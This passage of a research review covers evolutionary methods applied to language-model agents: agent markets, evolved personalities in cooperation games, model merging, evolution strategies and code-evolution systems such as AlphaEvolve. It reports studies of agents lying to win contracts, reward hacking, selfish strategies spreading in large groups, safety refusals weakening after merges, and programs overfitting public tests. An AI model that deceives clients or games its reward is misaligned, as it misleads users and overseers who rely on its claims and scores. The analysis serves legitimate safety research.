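The collapse in accuracy is the correlated response described earlier. Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and at 0.78 in the neutral control alone. The researchers had also turned off extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. An agent told to stay silent therefore saved money but had nowhere to write out the long multiplication, which led to wrong answers.

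The paper says the result looks somewhat like reward hacking, but notes that nobody specified a reward function or told the agents how they would be paid. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, and a payment rule can have flaws just as a grader can, so this objection isn't decisive. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that the market had no owner who wanted correct answers. If a company had set up the same market to buy arithmetic, paying for any answer at all would be an obvious flaw, and the silent calculators would be exploiting it.

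Pilgrim and colleagues also compare the agents to the selfish AI systems that Hendrycks describes, but note that no agent pursued its own interest. The comparison partly fits, because silence kept the agents in business and a customer who paid 100 units for a wrong number would have been worse off. But the agents gained nothing from being wrong, since a brief agent with correct answers would have survived just as well. A cheat in a trade, by contrast, gains exactly what its partner loses.

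The problem might therefore also be fairly easy to fix if someone can check the answers. Going by the final averages, a careful agent writes 283 more tokens per question than a silent one and makes 0.84 fewer errors. If a market charged for tokens and also fined errors, careful agents would earn more than silent ones with any fine above about 340 units, so the 500 units from the other market would be enough. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing mixed incentives but have not done so. They also note that in some fields checking is impossible, or possible but rarely done.

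The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. They describe the design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function, and they present it as a demonstration that such effects can occur. The experiment can't establish how common they are in real markets. The agents also never interacted, so none could profit by taking from another, as they could in a game.

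### Personalities in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2023) evolved a population of 30 agents that played this game repeatedly. Each agent's gene was a sentence of about ten words describing its personality. Llama 2, a model from Meta, used this sentence to generate a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds.

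For 1,000 generations, agents left offspring in proportion to their average payoff. About 5% of the time, Llama 2 rephrased the parent's sentence to sound either more cooperative or more selfish, chosen at random.

Suzuki and Arita's 2024 journal version, which has the same title, reports 15 runs, in which agents cooperated 31% of the time on average. Cooperation rose and fell over the generations. In one run, it stayed near 5% until about generation 300, reached 75% around generation 850 and dropped to 15% about 50 generations later. Near the peak, a common personality was "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success." The personality that ended the cooperation was "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs."

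The experiment doesn't establish that selection favored defection. Choosing the direction of each mutation at random removes the most obvious source of bias, but not all of it. The most selfish of the seven starting sentences produced about 10% cooperation and the most generous only about 70%. Llama 2 evidently defected some of the time even when given a warm personality, so rephrasing without any selection might also have settled below 50% cooperation.

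Suzuki and Arita ran a control in which the gene was the list of 16 moves and mutation flipped some of them. Cooperation averaged 50%. Selection still operated in this version, so it is not a neutral control, and random flips alone would tend toward 50%.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) describes a game in which seven GPT-4 agents could cheat on a test and give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. When the sentences describing the agents' personalities evolved, cheating was common in one of five runs and soon disappeared in two others. The paper describes no neutral control, and with only seven agents, one personality can easily take over by luck.

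Suzuki and Arita's *Evolutionary ecology of words* (2025) uses a more open-ended contest than their earlier work. Each agent carries a word, a language model decides which of two neighboring words wins, and the loser adopts the winner's word. When the contest was between strong animals, many new species emerged from a few well-known ones. But a language model also produces the mutations, so selection and mutation bias may well push in the same direction.

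### Advice passed on in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied generosity between strangers. Twelve agents start with ten units each. In every round they form pairs, and the donor in each pair decides how much to give. The recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so they can't return favors directly. But the donor learns how much the recipient last gave, how much the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps. Donors can therefore give less to an agent that has been stingy.

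After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, then write their own strategies. Each new agent therefore inherits suggestions from six parents and is free to ignore them. The process runs for ten generations.

The results depended heavily on the model. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of five runs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, average wealth fell slightly in all five. Several runs with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then crashed. The three successful Claude runs had average donations of 50% to 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only if initial donations are above some threshold, but five runs are too few to confirm this.

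The strategies also grew more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent opened by donating 40% and then matched the average of recent donations it saw. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62% and gave less to anyone who had donated under 24%. It also planned to give more in the last 14% of rounds. That rule never took effect because agents didn't know how long the game would last, and selection can't remove a useless rule that does no harm. In the GPT-4o samples, the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

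The two terms of the Price equation suggest how to separate the causes. Selection for generosity should make survivors more generous than the agents the loop discards, while mutation bias toward generosity should make new agents more generous than the survivors whose advice they read. Selection favored the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and in two of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

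Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this fits a mutation bias. They propose testing for one by comparing new agents against a fixed background population, but did not run this test. They also call the effect of selection in their data quite weak. The agents knew the rules, including that the top half would survive, so a new agent could think of a better strategy than the advice it had received. Pilgrim and colleagues ruled out this possibility by withholding this information from their agents. The donor game shows that societies built on different models can end up with very different levels of cooperation, but it does not show that selection produced those levels.

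### Selection among ready-made strategies

Mutation bias is easier to deal with if models write all the strategies before selection starts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. "Neutral" here describes an attitude, not a neutral control. They turned the strategies into code, and for each match, each agent drew one at random from the set for its attitude.

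After every tournament, the software replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of another, picked with probability proportional to its payoff. It repeated this until all the agents had the same attitude. Biologists call this a Moran process. There is no mutation, so there is no mutation bias. A neutral control is also unnecessary, because simple theory predicts that if payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its share of the starting population.

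Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and three styles of prompt, running each of the twelve combinations 500 times with populations of twelve agents. When the attitudes started with equal shares, the aggressive one took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the combination. This was always less than the third expected by chance, so selection clearly worked against aggression. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten combinations, and the neutral one narrowly led in the other two. Those two attitudes behaved almost identically, so it matters little which of them won.

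One reason is that cooperative and neutral strategies can retaliate. Willis and colleagues had observed that these strategies tend to cooperate first and then copy the opponent's last move. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned barely more than one point a round against any opponent, while its cooperative strategies earned three against each other.

The aggressive strategies were also badly designed, at least at first. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies, aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 23%. Random errors also helped the aggressive agents. In one test, two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping. With one style of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive agents took over in 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

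Larger groups gave a much worse result. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each run an AI assistant. Each user's setup is one of three models plus an attitude, either selfish or collective. The assistants play in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one other user and is more likely to copy that user's setup if it earned more. Users also occasionally switch model or attitude at random. These switches favor neither attitude, so without selection half of the users would be collective.

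Willis and colleagues used three games. In the public goods game, all contributions are doubled and shared equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst possible total, to 100%, the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
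|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selection favored the selfish attitude in every case except the common pool with groups of 4. Group size matters because, in the public goods game for example, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to selection between groups. A group of 4 will sometimes consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and if that group does very well, other users copy its members.

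Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between the two sets of results and leaves open whether the selection rule or population size explains it. The number of agents in each game seems more likely to explain it, because Willis and colleagues changed only that and got very different outcomes under the same rule. A player who defects against one opponent for 1,000 rounds will face retaliation. But in an anonymous group of 64, the others see only how many players cooperated, so they can't punish the defector without hurting everyone.

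The large groups provide the best evidence in any of these experiments that selection can favor selfish behavior. Selfish agents gained at their group's expense, spread well beyond the share expected without selection, and usually spread less when the researchers changed the group size. However, the researchers had asked the models for selfish strategies, so selection made the behavior more common but did not create it.

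### Agents that rewrite themselves

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the language of evolution quite differently, to describe an agent rewriting its own instructions. Pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own true abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the agents' claims. An auditing model compared those claims with the facts. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its instructions to do better, but it did this only once.

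The paper concludes that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy," meaning one that rare alternatives cannot invade once a population has adopted it. But the experiment had no population to invade. The loop neither copied nor discarded any agents, so all of the change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation and none to the selection term.

Most of the deception was also there from the start. When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before the rewrite and 90–98% afterward. The share of turns with deceptive content rose more, from 36–64% to 48–78%. Win rates rose from at most 10% to 20–48%. This behavior is worrying, but it is evidence of what models do when they think about how to win rather than of the effects of selection.

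Ying and colleagues also asked some agents to reflect with honesty as their goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, but the auditor counted more false claims per session from it than after unguided reflection. The result is therefore little evidence of whether honest bidders can compete.

Researchers could test whether selection favors deception by starting with bidders that differ in how much they lie, copying the winners' instructions without showing any agent the results, and comparing the outcome with random copying. The bidders would have to differ more than these six models, nearly all of which lied at least once in most sessions. Selection could therefore have acted on how much the models lied, but hardly on whether they lied.

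## Evolving model weights by merging and mutation

The loops so far mostly changed text, but developers can also evolve a model's weights. The method that takes the least compute is model merging, which combines several existing models into one without further training. It usually requires fine-tuned versions of the same base model (copies that developers have trained further on narrower data), so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. The simplest merge averages the counterparts, so a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another becomes 0.4.

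Merging the weights of language models often produces a working model that combines some of their skills. But a bad mixing ratio can ruin the merged model, and hobbyists mostly found good ratios by trial and error.

### Evolving the recipe for a merge

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the search for ways to merge models. They wanted a model that could solve math problems in Japanese. They started with one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at math in English, all based on Mistral 7B.

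The merging method starts from the differences between each source model's weights and the base model's. It drops some of these differences, settles conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, and adds the rest to the base. The recipe has two numbers for each source, the share of its differences to keep and how strongly to add them, so a recipe for three sources has six numbers.

A standard algorithm called CMA-ES varies the recipe. It draws a batch of recipes at random around a center, scores them, moves the center toward the better ones and adjusts how widely it draws in each direction. For a recipe of six numbers, the default batch is nine recipes, so the 1,000 trials in this experiment amount to about 110 rounds.

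In each trial, the software builds a merged model and scores it, but only the recipe influences later rounds, much as an animal passes on its genes and not its body. This limits what selection can produce, because the recipe's six numbers can strengthen or weaken behaviors that the source models already have but have little room to encode new ones.

Akiba and colleagues evolved a second kind of recipe that changes the route through the network but not the weights. It consists of 192 switches that include or skip particular layers of two models, plus scaling factors for the signals between layers.

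A recipe's fitness was its model's accuracy on 1,069 grade-school math problems from the test set of the GSM8K benchmark, translated into Japanese. The final test used the remaining 250 problems. An answer counted as correct if its last number was right and the text was in Japanese.

The three source models got 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% of the final test right, and the model merged with the best six-number recipe got 52.0%. The same merging method with standard settings reached 35.2%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems reached at most 43.2%. Adding the evolved route raised the score from 52.0% to 55.2%, but that gain of eight problems out of 250 could easily be luck.

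Abilities that were not under selection also changed. The average score on nine Japanese language tasks rose from 66.1 for the Japanese source model to 70.5 for the merge, but the score on one of them, a test of inference between sentences, fell from 72.1 to 65.7. These are correlated responses, like the loss of accuracy among the silent calculators.

### Populations of models

M2N2, a later Sakana AI method described in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), uses the models themselves as parents. It keeps an archive of models and merges two at a time. It cuts both parents' lists of weights at the same random point, then mixes them in one ratio before the cut and in the reverse ratio after it. A child's early layers might therefore come mostly from one parent and its later layers mostly from the other. If the child beats the worst model in the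 archive, it joins the archive and can become a parent.

Crossover of this kind is useful only while the parents differ, so M2N2 makes the models compete for points on each example. In a task with right and wrong answers, each example is worth one point, split equally among the models that solve it, so a model that solves an example alone gets the whole point. A model with a rare skill can therefore survive despite low overall accuracy, as the specialists did in GEPA.

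M2N2 also selects which models to merge. It picks the first parent by its share of the points, then prefers a second parent that does well on the examples where the first does badly, with extra weight on examples that few models solve. Abrantes and colleagues call this preference "attraction".

They tested the method on a math model, which scored 74.2 on math and 0 on a web-shopping benchmark, and an agent model, which scored 6.3 and 88.9. The evolved merge scored 40.2 and 86.8, losing nearly half of the math model's math score. Its average of 63.5 was higher than the averages from a plain genetic algorithm (60.1) and CMA-ES (49.1). Without the movable cut, the average fell to 61.2. Without attraction, it was 63.0, too small a difference to mean much with three runs.

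When models share the points for each problem, the first model to find an exploit that works on unsolved problems would get all the points for them, and attraction would make it a favored mate. As the exploit spread, its carriers would split those points, so each would gain less from it. If the score were plain accuracy, each carrier would keep getting full credit.

M2N2 used no mutation on large models, because random changes to their weights rarely help. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, used both mutation and crossover. Their method, GENOME, started with ten small models, each fine-tuned for a different domain, and evolved only the compact set of weights that fine-tuning had added to each one.

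GENOME picks parent models at random in proportion to their scores and averages their weights, counting the better parent more heavily. Mutation adds slight noise to about a fifth of the weights in some models. The top scorers survive automatically, and the remaining places go to models drawn at random, again in proportion to their scores. An extended version, GENOME+, also moves every model slightly toward the best one and away from the worst, then combines the answers of the final top three.

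Fitness came from 200 examples per task, and the test used about 1,000 others. Averaged over 12 datasets, GENOME+ scored 24% higher than the best starting model, in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which survival was random:

| Test | Best starting model | GENOME+ with random survival | GENOME+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 26.6 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
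| Math (GSM8K) | 40.8 | 45.0 | 51.2 |
| Reading and reasoning (DROP) | 30.4 | 38.5 | 47.1 |

About half of the improvement on DROP remained when survival was random. Random survival is only a partial neutral control, because scores still affected which models became parents, how the software mixed them and which three gave the final answers. Still, selective survival contributed substantially on all three tests.

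### Overfitting and exploits in evolved merges

None of these three studies reports reward hacking or self-favoring behavior. Their methods were much better suited to detecting a simpler problem, overfitting to the examples used to measure fitness.

*GeNeX* (2026), which discusses this problem in machine learning generally, explains that the risk grows when a developer repeatedly checks scores against a small set of examples. Suppose 1,000 recipes all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each gets an independent score on 1,069 problems. The luckiest will appear about five points better than it is. With 100 models and only 200 examples, the error is about nine points. The error should be smaller in practice, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. All three studies used separate test questions, so this kind of luck does not inflate their main results. *Model Merging* (2026) describes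 ways to estimate fitness from even fewer examples, which saves computing time but makes a separate test more important.

Contamination is harder to avoid. Akiba and colleagues first considered using GSM8K's training problems to set fitness, but the math models had already trained on them, so the scores were inaccurate. Abrantes and colleagues used 1,319 of those problems with an earlier version of one of the same math models. If that version had also trained on them, selection partly favored merges that remembered answers. The final scores would still be valid because they came from different problems, but worse parents may have been selected along the way.

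A public leaderboard can also serve as the evaluator. The Automerger project merges two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Successful merges enter the leaderboard and can become parents themselves. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models that overfit the leaderboard's tasks. That seems likely to me, but they did not measure it.

As with evolved prompts, fresh questions can't expose a flaw in the grading if the same rule grades them. In the Japanese math experiment, a merged model could write irrelevant Japanese text followed by the right number and pass both during the search and on the fresh questions. But it is hard to get the right number without solving the problem, so there was probably little to exploit. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Bayesian optimization, a search method without a breeding population,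 can find competitive mixing ratios with fewer evaluations. Switching to this method would not remove a grading flaw, because the search would still maximize the same score.

The studies could hardly have detected self-favoring behavior, because no model could take anything from another or interfere with the choice of parents. Each model answered questions, shopped or drew pictures alone. The experimenters' software did all the copying, unlike in experiments where models copy and mutate their own weights.

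Abrantes and colleagues suspect that selection favors models that stay easy to merge, because a model that diverges too far would produce broken offspring and its lineage would die out. This trait would help a model reproduce without making it better at the task, though it need not harm anyone. The researchers have not tested for this selection. A test would need a control in which survival is random, because repeated averaging makes models more similar even without selection.

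### Safety behavior after merging

An evolutionary loop that scores models only on math does not select for those that still refuse dangerous requests. Akiba and colleagues say that their study did not cover alignment, and none of GENOME's 12 datasets tests for refusals. The available evidence comes from merges made without evolution.

According to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small but important set of failures in simple merges, such as models that nominally refuse a harmful request but leak technical hints. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed each of two instruction-tuned models with its base model in varying ratios. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language got worse, while scores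 on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat.

That paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The claim is reasonable for the mixtures measured in the paper, but it isn't a general rule, because a merge can behave in ways that neither parent does.

Evolution could make the loss worse if models that refuse less also score higher. Developers could add a safety test to the fitness function. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) similarly adds a second goal to M2N2's approach, a preference for weights of zero. Developers who added a safety test would need a different one for the held-out evaluation.

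### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies also make random changes to weights, but they keep no competing lineages. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune models with billions of weights. In each round, the software makes 30 copies of one model, adds a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies. It then updates the original model:

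θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the model's weights, N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, and α sets the size of the step. Zᵢ is the score of copy i, rescaled so that the average is zero. The update moves the weights toward the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below. The software then discards all the copies and starts again from the updated model.

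Because the rescaled scores average zero, the sum divided by N is the covariance between score and noise for each weight. Apart from scaling, this is the selection term of the Price equation. But no copy has descendants, so a copy that finds an exploit cannot start a lineage that takes over. The exploit persists only if the average moves far enough toward it.

Evolution strategies have scaled quickly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a kind of noise that takes less computation, which makes large populations practical. Kaya and Hashemi's *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) improved on it with models of up to 14 billion weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) tested evolution strategies on models of up to 32 billion weights. Given several attempts at a problem, these models were more likely to solve it than models trained with reinforcement learning.

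### Whether evolution strategies hack rewards less

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues trained a model to be concise. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. When the question asked for a primary color, for example, the shortest correct answer was "Red," so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

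Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards without any penalty, and Qiu and colleagues observed no reward hacking. *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the paper, mentions a couple of hacked answers from evolution strategies too, though far fewer than from GRPO.

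This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one very simple reward, with four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because evolution strategies favor weights whose neighbors also score well, and exploits usually lack such neighbors.

Suppose honest behavior scores 0.6 and survives the noise, while an exploit scores 0.9 when intact and 0.3 when noise breaks it. The exploit's neighborhood has the higher average score only if noise breaks the exploit in fewer than half of the copies, a condition a sturdy exploit would easily meet. Similarly, an exploit in a prompt stops spreading if rewriting removes it too often.

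The main question is whether exploits tend to be fragile. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites work that links reward hacking to sharp optima, where small changes to the weights matter a lot, and that reduces it by smoothing. But a commenter on the forum post doubts that hacking is generally more brittle, because the training process has no separate category for it. Qiu and colleagues say their explanation still lacks direct evidence.

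They also found that evolution strategies changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did, which they took as a sign that the model had kept its other abilities. Later experiments by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, cast doubt on whether this holds generally. They trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles. With evolution strategies, its accuracy on an older commonsense task fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after the puzzle score had leveled off, while with GRPO it stayed stable.

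Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a larger model on four tasks in a row. General knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Instruction following rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

They attribute most of the movement to drift unrelated to the task. The updates are a random walk along directions that don't affect the score, and the squared distance from the starting weights grows as α²dT/N, where d is the number of weights and T the number of rounds. With their settings and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives distances of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth.

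Biologists would call this drift, and like genetic drift, it weakens as the population grows. It could erode a safety behavior that the reward doesn't measure, even if selection never acts against that behavior. These experiments measured knowledge, common sense and instruction following, so they can't show whether this happens.

A fairer test of reward hacking would use tasks with several known exploits and compare the two methods at equal reward. *ESSA* (2025) has already applied an evolution strategy to training on human preferences, where the score is much easier to game than in arithmetic. Researchers could also add increasing amounts of noise to the weights of models that already hack their reward, and see whether the exploits fail at lower noise levels than legitimate skills do.

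## Programs evolved by language models: what is inherited

Random changes usually break a computer program, and they rarely improve a large model's weights either. Before language models, people who evolved programs had to design the allowed mutations by hand for each kind of problem. A language model is trained on enough human code to generate changes that usually leave the program able to run and occasionally improve it. This made it practical to evolve programs for hard problems.

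### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, set the pattern for later systems. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values and lines wrap around the edges. The researchers wrote most of the program, which adds points one at a time, always taking the allowed point with the highest priority. Only the short function that assigns priorities evolved, and it began by giving every point the same priority.

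FunSearch divides its database of programs into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. To make a new program, it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code. The prompt shows the worse program as version 0 and the better one as version 1, then ends with the heading of version 2, and the model writes the code that follows. If the result runs correctly, it joins the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes every program on the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

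The loop used about a million samples from a fast but fairly limited model. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only in four of 140 runs.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, evolves files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and it benefits from stronger models, which FunSearch did not. On more than 50 math problems, it matched the best known constructions about 75% of the time and beat them about 20% of the time.

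Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a database that records each program's parents. The customer is responsible for the evaluator, the software that runs the programs and sends back the scores.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outside researchers mostly study open-source systems built on the same plan. OpenEvolve is a reimplementation by Asankhaya Sharma. ShinkaEvolve comes from Sakana AI, which also made the evolved merges. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) designed it to need fewer samples.

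### One edit through the loop

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier. The database supplies a parent program, whose classifier gets 86.2% of images right, and, as inspiration, an earlier program whose classifier gets 79.6% right. The prompt contains both programs, their scores and a request for an improvement.

The model's output describes the network as too simple and contains two edits. One replaces the three lines that define the network's three blocks with six lines that define six blocks. The other switches to a training algorithm that also keeps the weights small. Each edit quotes the exact lines to be replaced, so ordinary software can apply it. The evaluator then trains the new network, tests it and returns the scores. The child program can then be used as a parent.

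According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct child programs with top scores return to the database. To keep some variety, the database can use islands or MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group.

The child inherits exactly every line that the edit doesn't change. This copying is much more faithful than the rewriting in the four-prompt example, which could easily lose an exploit. A flaw in a part of the program that no edit changes passes to every descendant.

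Child programs can also take ideas from programs that are not their parents. In ShinkaEvolve, a model periodically reads the recent programs, summarizes what worked and adds its advice to later prompts. A useful trick can therefore pass between lineages, somewhat as bacteria pick up genes from their neighbors, and the recorded family tree will not show this transfer.

The programs do not copy themselves. But the model that edits a program also reads its comments, so a comment such as "do not change this function" could in principle protect the code around it. That would be a very simple self-favoring trait, though none of the studies discussed here reports one.

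### How ShinkaEvolve picks parents

ShinkaEvolve can choose parents in several ways. The method Lange and colleagues recommend weights each program by the product of two numbers. The first rises from 0 to 1 as the program's score goes from far below its island's median to far above it. The second is 1/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of offspring the program already has.

Suppose a strong program gets 0.9 for its score and has eight offspring. Its weight is 0.9 × 1/(1 + 8), or 0.1. A program with a median score gets 0.5, and if it has no offspring, its weight is 0.5. The median-scoring program is then five times as likely to be the next parent.

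This rule limits how fast any lineage can take over, whether it carries a real improvement or an exploit. ShinkaEvolve also compares the code of each new program with the other programs on its island. If the similarity is above 95%, a language model decides whether the new program is different enough to be worth running.

### What the family trees contain

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected full records of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs lasted 100 iterations each and used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX, which changes its own search strategy during a run. They covered five language models, six math problems and ten programming contest problems. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can return to any point in a run and try something different.

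The lineages were short, with a median of six steps from the starting program to the best one in math and four in the contests. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since programs on those branches may have served as inspiration.

If each new program's parent were chosen at random from all the earlier programs, the program at iteration *n* would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* steps from the start on average. The typical run found its best program around iteration 75 in math and 49 in the contests, which gives about 4.9 and 4.5 steps. The observed lineages of four to six steps are about what random choice would produce, so their depth doesn't show whether selection worked.

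In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. The main text describes these as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes comments, blank lines and lines that differ only in their numbers. In one run, a setting changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back within five iterations, then did so again.

The share of returning lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected, because the stock of deleted lines that an edit might restore keeps growing. Still, the trend points to a limit on what these programs inherit. A child receives its parent's code but usually no record of what its ancestors tried and dropped, so the model keeps suggesting the same things. The chains of rewrites that Gurkan and colleagues ran without selection also kept returning to old structures, so the repetition is probably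 a mutation bias.

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the edits into nine types. Changing numerical settings was the most common, but edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm were more likely to raise the score. Adding or removing an outside software library seemed to help most, but this was the only type for which the model's labels failed a check against a human's.

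### Replaying and retuning

EvoReplay let researchers test how much of a breakthrough was luck. They took 36 moments when a run found a new best program and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

The paper concludes from this that the gains are broadly reproducible from the same prompt. But the 76% compares total scores, not gains. If the parent already had 95% of the breakthrough's score, a typical replay would score below the parent. The result fits a process of selection in which most edits lower the score and the loop keeps the rare ones that happen to raise it.

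In the second test, the researchers checked whether evolution was mostly adjusting numbers. A language model picked adjustable constants in 36 programs from the middle of runs, typically six per program. A standard tuning algorithm then tried 24 combinations of values without changing the rest of the code. This improved 22 of the programs. The researchers compared 15 tuned programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 did at least as well. On one geometry problem, 100 iterations of evolution had reached 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

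Late in a math run, a tuning algorithm that uses little compute can often replace the language model. The test is weaker evidence about the early part of a run, because the tuned programs had already evolved. Applying the same tuning to programs that a model had written from scratch would have shown whether the inherited structure mattered.

Evolution selected programs on the contests' public tests, and the researchers later scored 30 sequences of winning programs on the held-out private tests used for judging. Both scores rose from the first program to the last in nine sequences, the public score rose while the private score fell in another nine, and the private score did not change in the remaining 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Programs can therefore inherit changes that suit only the public tests, even when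 the grading works correctly.

### Evolution against independent sampling

A loop can produce excellent programs even when inheritance contributes little, because a capable model might have written them anyway if asked often enough. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine math problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They gave each method $20 per problem and used models from the same family, Gemini 2.5.

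The first baseline is best-of-*n* sampling, with no inheritance. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The second baseline generates a batch of programs, includes a random selection of those that ran in the prompt for the next batch, and repeats. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

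The second baseline is close to a neutral control. Earlier programs influence later ones, but among programs that run, a higher score doesn't raise the chance of being shown to the model. It isn't fully neutral because the model can still favor the more promising examples. Compared with sampling from scratch, this baseline did better on four problems, worse on two and the same on three. This suggests that showing the model earlier programs helps somewhat, and that choosing them by score may add little.

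The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could explain some of the differences. The results also depend on the setup. In an earlier workshop version, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues found that sampling from scratch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems, twice as many as in the later paper.

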